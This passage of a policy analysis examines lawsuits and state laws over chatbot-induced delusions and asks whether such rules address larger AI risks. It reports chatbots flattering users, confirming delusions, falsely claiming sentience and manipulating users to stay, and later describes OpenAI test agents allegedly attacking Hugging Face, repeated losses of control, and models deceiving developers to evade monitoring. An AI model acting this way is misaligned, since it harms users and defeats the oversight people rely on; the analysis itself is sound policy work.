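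Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law interpreted the ruling to mean that chatbot output isn't protected speech. But Conway wrote only that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage, which left the company free to raise the defence again. She also treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. The case settled before an appeals court could review her reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

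OpenAI could cite a 1991 case to argue that strict liability doesn't apply to a chatbot's advice, because the advice consists of ideas in words. Two people became critically ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms, and sued the publisher. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, so strict liability didn't apply.

Unlike a book, a chatbot can remember a user's diagnosis and adapt its replies to please him, and engineers choose whether it does either. Product liability is therefore a reasonable basis for claims about a chatbot's memory or its training on users' clicks. Courts will still find it hard to separate design from content, because a jury has to read what a chatbot wrote to judge whether it was too sycophantic.

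The question is now before another federal court in Florida. A widow suing over the university shooting argued in October 2026 that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Section 230

Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped to create, so it is a weak defence for a chatbot's replies. A chatbot company could argue that its model learned from other people's writing and that the user's messages prompted the reply, but that argument seems unlikely to succeed. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit.

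The defence has had limited success even for social media companies, whose users write most of the content. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge again rejected it in suits over young people's mental health and sent three cases to trial. Meta tried to appeal similar rulings in federal court before any trial. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), an appeals panel dismissed those appeals because the court did not yet have the power to hear them. A chatbot company that lost the same argument in a western federal court would probably also have to wait until after trial to appeal. That makes the defence less useful, because much of the value of immunity is in avoiding the trial.

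### Terms of use and earlier illness

In its answer to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI said their son had broken its terms of use, which prohibit anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. The family disputes that these points excuse the company.

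The terms of use are the weaker defence. California generally doesn't let a manufacturer escape strict liability through a contract with the customer, and misuse is a defence only if it was hard to foresee. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was, because the company has estimated how many of its users show signs of psychosis or mania. The terms also can't bind someone like Suzanne Adams, who was allegedly harmed by another person's conversations with a chatbot.

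Warnings can still help a company. After ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the story. A person with a delusion believes the chatbot's false claims, so the ruling may not help OpenAI much with Lines.

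Earlier illness is a better defence, although it mainly affects causation and the size of the award. A jury might decide that Lines's mania would have run the same course without ChatGPT. In the social media cases, the two sides similarly argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have a reason to bring cases for people with no earlier illness. Tech Justice Law stresses that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in one of its October suits, had no history of mental health problems. Such cases may be easier to win, but they misrepresent who is most at risk.

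### What discovery can reveal

In discovery, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The lawyers in the San Francisco cases expect terabytes of data. Internal documents could show whether OpenAI's staff warned about delusions before the company released GPT-4o, which safeguards the company tested and rejected, and how many similar complaints it had received. Outside researchers can't get this information.

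Full chat logs matter just as much, because a complaint quotes the worst messages, but a jury also needs to know how often the chatbot disagreed and what the user had written first. The suit for Adams's estate relies on conversations that Soelberg posted on social media, and alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the rest. Sometimes the full logs no longer exist. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within about 30 days after a user deletes it, and someone who recovers from a delusion may well delete their chats out of embarrassment.

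Discovery can also be unpleasant for the plaintiffs. OpenAI reportedly asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended their son's memorial service. The documents a company hands over often stay secret, because judges commonly order both sides to keep sensitive material confidential, and the case may settle before anyone presents it in court.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

Lawsuits would be a poor substitute for regulation if they took as long as the social media cases. That litigation goes back to 2021, and jury selection for the first test trial in California began in January 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026). At that pace, the first ChatGPT trial would begin around 2030 and would concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025.

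The social media cases also show that slow suits can eventually succeed. Within about two months of the start of jury selection, a California jury found social media companies liable for harm to a young user, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Lawyers on both sides use such test trials to estimate what the remaining cases are worth. If a jury awarded Lines $300,000, OpenAI could estimate what a thousand similar claims would cost and compare that with the price of a safeguard. When a settlement is secret, like Garcia's, only the parties and their insurers have this information.

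Even public verdicts would award damages for only some of the harm, because lawyers who work for a share of the award prefer cases that involve a death or a long hospital stay and have a saved chat log. A woman who lost her savings and her marriage to a delusion, then recovered and deleted the conversations, might never find a lawyer.

However, the threat of lawsuits can change a product before any verdict. In November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, Character Technologies stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The FTC was also questioning the company by then, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. It protected children who used the company's chatbots, but it didn't protect adults or bind competitors.

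## What chatbot laws require

A statute can impose on all companies a duty that a verdict or settlement imposes on only one. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 US states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills that year, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). Both parties support such laws. *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) attributes 53% of the bills it tracked to Democrats and 46% to Republicans.

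Most of these laws target teenage suicide and sexual content, so any help they give someone with a delusion is partly accidental. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes two more that take effect in January 2027. California has passed a second law, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the law's full text.

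| Law | Begins | Who must be told the chatbot isn't human | Who is protected from manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Everyone, at the start and every three hours | Nobody |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Anyone likely to be misled; known minors every three hours | Nobody |
| Washington | January 2027 | Everyone, every three hours; minors every hour | Minors |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Anyone likely to be misled; minors every three hours | Minors |
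| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Children, periodically | Children |

All five also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. WashU Law lists laws in Idaho and Nebraska that take effect in July 2027. It is too early to measure what most of these laws achieve, but one can compare each duty with research on how the harm arises.

Chatbot laws differ in which chatbots they cover. SB 243 covers systems that give human-like replies, can sustain a relationship and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and it excludes some software for research, education and productivity. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the law doesn't cover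 ChatGPT. Brooks, Torres and Lines all used ChatGPT, so a law limited to apps marketed as companions would not have applied to their cases. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to exempt some of their key products from state rules.

### Telling people it is a machine

The New York Legislature's *Section 1702* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This helps people who think they are talking to one. But Michael Lines allegedly believed that ChatGPT was God, and Ms. A thought it could help her talk to her dead brother. The notice would not have contradicted either belief, because neither of them thought ChatGPT was human.

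Experiments also suggest that the notice does little to protect people from persuasion or flattery. In Lin and colleagues' study, chatbots persuaded voters who knew they were talking to an AI. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies had much the same effect whether or not people thought a human had written them. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study companion chatbots, have warned that reminders might even distress isolated people whose main source of comfort is the chatbot.

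A notice that the chatbot tends to agree with its users would be more relevant. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who knew about this tendency spiralled into delusion less often, though some still did.

Stopping chatbots from making false claims about themselves would probably help more. In the 19 people's logs, the chatbots often claimed or implied that they were sentient. Washington will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, but a chatbot could still claim to be a conscious machine. Oregon and Adam's Law restrict claims of sentience, but only those made to minors. A similar rule for adults would need an exception for fiction, since many people ask chatbots to play a conscious robot.

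### Breaks, time limits and memory

SB 243 requires a break reminder every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. A teenager who chatted from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. would see two reminders and could ignore both. A person who is becoming manic doesn't feel tired, so a suggestion to rest may not do much.

From July 2027, Adam's Law instead limits a child to one-hour sessions and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. These limits fit the evidence better, because chatbots behave worse in long conversations and lack of sleep can bring on mania. However, a child could still use both hours in the middle of the night, or switch to another company's chatbot when the time runs out.

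The law also requires memory between conversations to be off by default, so a chatbot would no longer carry a user's delusion from one conversation to the next. But users aged 16 and 17 may still reopen an old conversation, which could revive the delusion even with memory off.

### Suicide protocols

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation", including a referral to a crisis service. Someone who thinks his neighbours are watching him may never mention suicide. A protocol for detecting suicidal ideation would therefore miss him for weeks, and might miss him altogether if he became dangerous to someone else, as Soelberg did.

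A referral may not be enough even for suicidal users. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help. Oregon's law requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral.

Adam's Law adds a duty when a company finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child. The company must either alert the parents or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent, if practicable. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, overstates the first requirement by writing that the company will have to alert the parents.

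Legislators could extend these protocols to delusions, but they would have to allow for many false alarms because delusions are so rare. Calling a parent or the police by mistake could do real damage, whereas a wrongly flagged user would lose little if the chatbot became more sceptical and stopped elaborating on their theory. A sensible law would require the chatbot to make these changes at a low threshold, and require a call only when someone seems to be in danger.

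### Posing as a therapist

Illinois passed the best-known law on AI therapy, HB 1806, in August 2025. It forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients therapeutically on its own. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed similar restrictions the same year.

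These laws protect people from a product that falsely claims professional skill. They do less to prevent delusions, because people who discuss a conspiracy or a mathematical discovery with ChatGPT don't think they are in therapy. Illinois may also keep out some products that work, since a company probably couldn't offer Therabot there without a therapist in charge. Adam's Law handles this better in principle, because it requires companies to prevent chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children but exempts products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates as medical devices.

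### Flattery and manipulation

Washington and Oregon restrict techniques that keep minors emotionally attached to a chatbot. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Washington's examples include imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship. Oregon requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from making a user feel guilty for leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of goodbyes with manipulative messages, and their experiments showed that such messages kept people talking.

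Ending this practice would make it easier for users to leave a conversation, but the chatbot may still have confirmed a delusion before they left.

Adam's Law comes closest to regulating sycophancy. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" when the user is a child. However, Rathje and colleagues' experiments suggest that one-sided facts change people's minds more than praise does. A chatbot could comply with this rule by no longer telling a boy that he is perceptive, yet still list all the ways his neighbours might be tracking him.

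A law against chatbots agreeing too much with users would be hard to write, since users are often right. Legislators could instead require companies to measure how often their chatbots endorse implausible beliefs over long conversations, and to publish the results. The attorneys general asked for something similar in their December letter, and automated tests such as DelusionEval could provide the measurements.

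### Children, adults and age checks

These laws require notices and suicide protocols for adults, who make up most of the reported cases of delusion. Nearly all their other requirements apply only to children.

Adam's Law could do more for adults if companies applied its child protections to everyone, which they must do unless they determine each user's age. Those protections limit flattery, memory and session length. Few companies are likely to choose this option, because many adults pay to use a chatbot for more than two hours a day.

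Most apps will get the user's age bracket from the phone's operating system. For website users, Eichen and Leong expect California's attorney general to accept methods such as facial age estimation and government identification, but not a user's own statement of their age. Earlier laws mostly applied only when a company knew or had reason to know that a user was a minor, so companies had an incentive not to find out.

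The change also seems to leave a six-month gap. When Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will delete SB 243's rules for users known to be minors, but most of the replacement rules don't start until 1 July. Until then, neither statute will require companies to prevent sexual content or remind children to take breaks.

Some legislators want to keep children off companion chatbots altogether. New York's legislature approved such a ban in June 2026, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors, require companies to verify every user's age, and make chatbots state every 30 minutes that they aren't human. These reminders would help Lines no more than a notice every three hours would.

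The GUARD Act doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. In June, the House approved a different package on children's online safety (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, some covering chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

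### Reports and audits

From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to tell California each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are suicidal, if the company has more users overall, or if the company gets better at noticing which users are suicidal.

An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful evidence. According to a staff analysis for the California Legislature, it would have required companies to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide and to submit to independent audits. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill.

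Adam's Law restores audits for products that children can use. Before releasing a new chatbot, a company must assess risks that include severe psychological harm, which could cover delusions. It must also have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. The company must publish a summary of the audit report. The full report stays confidential, but the attorney general can obtain it for cause. Companies with revenue below $500 million, including many makers of companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032. Some of those makers may be too poor to pay damages.

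California's attorney general must also set up a public system for complaints about chatbots by 2028. Adults will be able to use it, so it could collect reports of delusions. But the law doesn't require companies to disclose how many users they have, so nobody could calculate the number of complaints per user.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation, so the penalty for a violation affecting 100,000 children could reach $500 million.

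### Regulators abroad

Italy acted early, using data protection law. In February 2023 its privacy regulator ordered Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for having no proper legal basis for processing the data and no effective age checks. Data protection law allowed the regulator to act without proving that Replika had made anyone ill, but it does not prevent a company that processes data lawfully from selling a sycophantic chatbot.

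Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. Both bans protect adults, so they may be broader than the American rules. They would be difficult to apply to sycophancy, because OpenAI can say that it never meant ChatGPT to agree with delusions, and a regulator would have to show that training on users' approval counts as a manipulative technique. The second ban might apply to a chatbot that keeps encouraging someone who has disclosed a psychotic illness, if a regulator could show that it exploited the illness.

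China's internet regulator proposed the most direct rules in December 2025. Its draft on human-like AI services would bar companies from making emotional dependence or addiction a design goal. Companies would have to look for signs of dependence and intervene, remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over if someone threatened suicide. Checking for dependence could catch a delusion earlier than a suicide protocol would. But it would also require companies to monitor users' emotions closely, which is particularly worrying in a country where the state can demand the records.

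In Britain, Ofcom, the communications regulator, explained in 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web, let users share content with each other or produce pornography. Some private conversations with a chatbot therefore fell outside the Act, and in February 2026 the government said it would close this gap. Australia's eSafety Commissioner demanded information from four companion chatbot companies in October 2025. Since March 2026, industry codes there have required chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. Neither country designed its rules to address false beliefs.

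### What the companies changed

OpenAI changed ChatGPT before most of these laws took effect. In August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it began suggesting that users take breaks. It doesn't appear to have published figures on how many did.

That October, OpenAI released figures for an updated GPT-5. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the update than from GPT-4o. In OpenAI's automated tests, the update behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined good behaviour, so the figures need outside confirmation. DelusionEval provides some confirmation for the later GPT-5.4, but in Sterna and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 never advised the user to take a break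 from the chatbot.

OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It had tried to remove the model the previous August, but restored it within days after users protested. By February, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o each day. No US chatbot law required the removal, which may have helped people prone to delusions more than any notice could. Some users grieved for the model, which suggests that companies should withdraw such products gradually.

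OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Parental controls protect few children if parents have to find them and switch them on. Snap's chief executive told the Senate in 2024 that about 400,000 of its 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Adam's Law avoids this problem by making the protective settings the default and locking them unless a parent has linked an account. ChatGPT for Teens also has protections on by default, though they are imperfect, according to Common Sense Media.

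All these figures measure how chatbots reply or how many people use a setting. Nobody has published data on whether fewer users now develop delusions.

### Privacy, support and free expression

A company has to check everyone's age to find out which users are children. People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and crimes, and some would reasonably hesitate if they had to show a passport first. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification is a failed idea from social media regulation and prefers transparency, parental controls and narrower safeguards. California's approach reduces the privacy risk because the phone passes on only an age bracket. The state's draft regulations also allow cryptographic methods that reveal nothing else about the user. People without a suitable phone may still have to show their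 face or an identity document.

Restrictions can also take away support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2025, arguing that the state couldn't prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". A daily limit is milder than a ban, but a girl who has spent two hours on her homework with a chatbot couldn't then ask it about a panic attack. It would be better to let conversations about a crisis continue past the limit. Children with violent parents may also fear that a chatbot will report them to their parents. Adam's Law partly addresses this by not requiring a company to alert a parent when doing so could seriously endanger the child.

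The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) that a federal bill would impose the same arrangement on all families. Default settings that parents can change are easier to defend against this complaint than a ban. They also led OpenAI to support Adam's Law. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version unless legislators amended it, though the Chamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction".

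Free speech may be the most serious legal objection. A notice that a chatbot isn't human states an undisputed fact, and courts usually allow such requirements. A rule against flattery or claims of sentience restricts what the chatbot writes, so a company could ask a judge to apply strict scrutiny. Limits on memory concern how the product works and are probably easier to defend. California would still need better evidence than it had for its ban on violent video games. It could gather some by requiring large companies to test a safeguard before it becomes universal. For example, a company could switch off memory for a random half of its consenting adult users, then compare how often the chatbot endorsed implausible beliefs in the two groups.

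## Whether rules built on present harms address larger AI risks

Chatbot laws apply to products that people already use. But an AI system might escape human control while its developer is still testing it, and the damage might be irreversible. People who worry about this risk argue that rules based on proven harm would come too late and would not cover the most dangerous work.

### Too late, and for the wrong activity

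Brauner and Chan helped collect signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In an essay in *Time* that August, they answered the complaint that the statement distracted from present harms. They take those harms seriously and think the larger danger has some of the same causes. Nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, and competition rewards companies for releasing them without enough checks. Future systems may be better than people at persuasion and planning, and Brauner and Chan want the design problem solved by then. Even a couple of decades, they write, is "little time to create the complex global governance structures necessary". Their timetable implies that rules triggered by harm would come too late, though they don't say so outright.

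*On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness* quotes a warning from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that, without enough caution, "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, rendering human intervention ineffective".

Waiting for proof is reasonable when people can recover from the first accident. If a faulty product causes a $200 million loss and the government then bans the fault, waiting has cost $200 million, but lawmakers have avoided writing rules against dangers that turned out to be imaginary. Waiting isn't reasonable when nobody can undo the harm. Liability also fails in such cases, because no courts would exist after human extinction, and the damage from even a lesser disaster could far exceed what any company owns.

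By Shavell's reasoning, officials should regulate a risk like this in advance if they have good grounds to think it is real. The main disagreement is over whether they have such grounds, and proof that chatbots have harmed people doesn't settle it.

The objection that rules built on present harms don't cover larger risks doesn't depend on whether AI could cause human extinction. A company could obey every companion chatbot law in the United States while training a far more capable model that no customer has used.

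### Does talk of extinction get in the way?

Many people who emphasise present harms reply that talk of catastrophe is part of the problem. *Nature* wrote in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Its premises are that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

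The paper finds little evidence for the first effect. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. More money could also fund work on present harms. The executives signed the extinction statement alongside many academics and others who had nothing to sell. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which asked for a pause in its 2023 letter, so he has a stake in the dispute, but the paper's point about causes is still good.

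A company can exploit the fear of extinction from AI without having created it. An established developer might welcome an expensive licence justified by that risk because a small competitor couldn't afford it. This is a good reason to examine who would benefit from a particular rule, but it is weak evidence against the risk itself. Costly rules on bias could protect established companies in the same way.

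### Testing the distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American. Some people read five headlines and short summaries about existential risks, others read about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be consistent across topics.

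The existential headlines worked as expected on beliefs about catastrophe. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
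|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How great their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they used a stricter standard to allow for chance results. Only the rise of 0.18 met it. The fall of 0.42, the only result that fits the distraction hypothesis, narrowly missed it, with an adjusted *P* value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. That fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so even the low end is a fall less than half as large as the earlier one.

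People in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of both about equally, even though human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring. Some may not have taken the question literally.

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop worrying about bias or misinformation. But they measured reactions just after people read a few headlines, and the distraction argument is mainly about institutions. Richards and colleagues complained that legislatures can pass only so many laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

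Evidence about institutions is more limited and mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as dangerous models. Britain's AI Safety Summit two days later focused on the most advanced systems. Neither example shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Newer surveys don't fill the gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 how their views of existential risk changed. People who attend such a talk are hardly typical, and a change in their fear of extinction would not show whether they had become less concerned about other things.

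### Is the choice a false one?

The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that regulators don't have to choose between addressing present harms and larger risks. In their view, amending a law against present harms when new dangers appear is easier for legislators than writing one from scratch. Fear of catastrophe can also win support for regulation from people who care little about discrimination or privacy.

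Arnold and Toner think the quarrel between "doomers" and "ethicists" mainly helps industry lobbyists. They list policies that each side could support for its own reasons. These policies include more technical expertise in government, better ways to measure AI systems, outside audits, incident tracking, disclosure and clear liability.

Present harms might make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that they can worsen other threats to humanity. For example, a country whose citizens believe nothing they read might respond badly to a pandemic. The idea is plausible, but the paper leaves estimates of its likelihood to later research, and a small reduction in misinformation might hardly change the risk.

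The political argument is also untested. Passing one AI law might make a legislature more willing to pass another, or let it claim it has already dealt with AI. It is easier to judge which legal tools would help with both present harms and larger risks.

### Tools that carry over

Testing models before release helps address both present harms and larger risks. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal abusive replies, how easily people can manipulate the model, and how much dangerous information it contains. The legal duty to test, the staff and some of the methods carry over from one kind of risk to the other, but the individual tests don't, since a test for confirming delusions won't detect knowledge of biological weapons.

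Arnold and Toner called the testing methods of 2024 rudimentary because testers rarely produced results that others could reproduce. A duty to test for present harms would give companies and governments a reason to pay for better methods. But a law that requires tests only before release would not protect against damage a model does during those tests. To address larger risks, the law would have to apply during the model's development.

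**Incident reporting** also helps with larger risks if the law counts near misses. Aviation authorities collect reports of planes that almost collided so that they can learn from them before a collision happens. California's planned complaints system for chatbots can't do this for an unreleased model, because the model has no customers. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on catastrophic risk, requires the largest developers to report some serious incidents. As passed, it lists a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, but a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count.

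**Outside audits** can be used for both present harms and larger risks, though the skills required differ. Brauner and Chan point out that audits have already exposed bias in face recognition, and think they could also catch AI systems that subvert human control. An auditor can compare a lender's error rates using a spreadsheet and the lender's records, but checking whether a developer can contain its models requires security specialists with access to its internal systems. The audits in Adam's Law will at least get large companies used to working with outside auditors.

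**Liability** only partly addresses larger risks. It gives a developer a reason to prevent harms it could pay for, including many cyberattacks, but does much less to prevent a catastrophe it could not pay for.

### Tools that don't

Bias metrics compare groups, so they can't detect a danger that everyone shares. A system that harmed every group equally would score a perfect 1 on the four-fifths test. Research into how bias arises may be more useful for addressing larger risks. The hospital algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and Brauner and Chan cite it as an example of the design problem that could make a much more capable system dangerous.

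Content labels identify a picture or recording as AI-generated. They don't limit what an AI system can do, so they could affect larger risks only by making the public better informed.

Age checks determine who may use a chatbot. They can protect a child from a companion app, but they are irrelevant to a model used only by its developer's own engineers.

By this measure, most of the chatbot laws do little about larger risks. Their notices, time limits and age rules concern the relationship between a product and its user. Assessments and audits are the most likely to help, but only a few of the laws require them.

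### From chatbots to unreleased models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Officials responded with some of the same laws they were using against chatbots.

In an August letter, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They also asked it to stop certain tests of its models' hacking ability until it showed it could run them safely. Stopping such tests removes one way to find out how dangerous a model is before release.

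Six of those states were among the eight that sued OpenAI in October over harm from ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the suits seek fines, the deletion of user data and restrictions on testing advanced models. Those restrictions would extend a case about a chatbot to models the public has never used. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which share the same lawyers, so the states' agreement on this point is weaker evidence than eight separate decisions would be. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident (Fortune).

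California went further on 16 November with a suit entirely about how OpenAI develops and tests its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests while failing to follow its own policies. It also argues that everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer is in danger and should not have to pay for protection from a company's experiments. Most of these people aren't OpenAI's customers, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful developer.

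California rejects "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's decisions. This is close to Gebru's argument about the flimsy bridge. But the state also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and mentions the race to build models that design their own successors. It is using past harm to seek protection from future harm as well.

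The allegations are unproven, but California can prove causation more easily than Michael Lines can, because OpenAI itself traced the attack to its agents. The state will find it harder to show that the danger continues. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI might reply that few of the testing incidents hurt anyone.

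The judge would also have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

Penalties alone would probably not change much. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled. An order requiring OpenAI to improve its safeguards would matter more, but it would not bind other companies.

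In November, four campaign groups used the same statute against more of the industry, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. This is the sort of coalition that Arnold and Toner hoped for. But private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, have to show that they lost money or property.

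The state lawsuit came four months after the attack, which is quick by legal standards, though a final order could take years. Lawsuits like these can reduce larger risks only if small failures come first and somebody notices them. According to California, OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.
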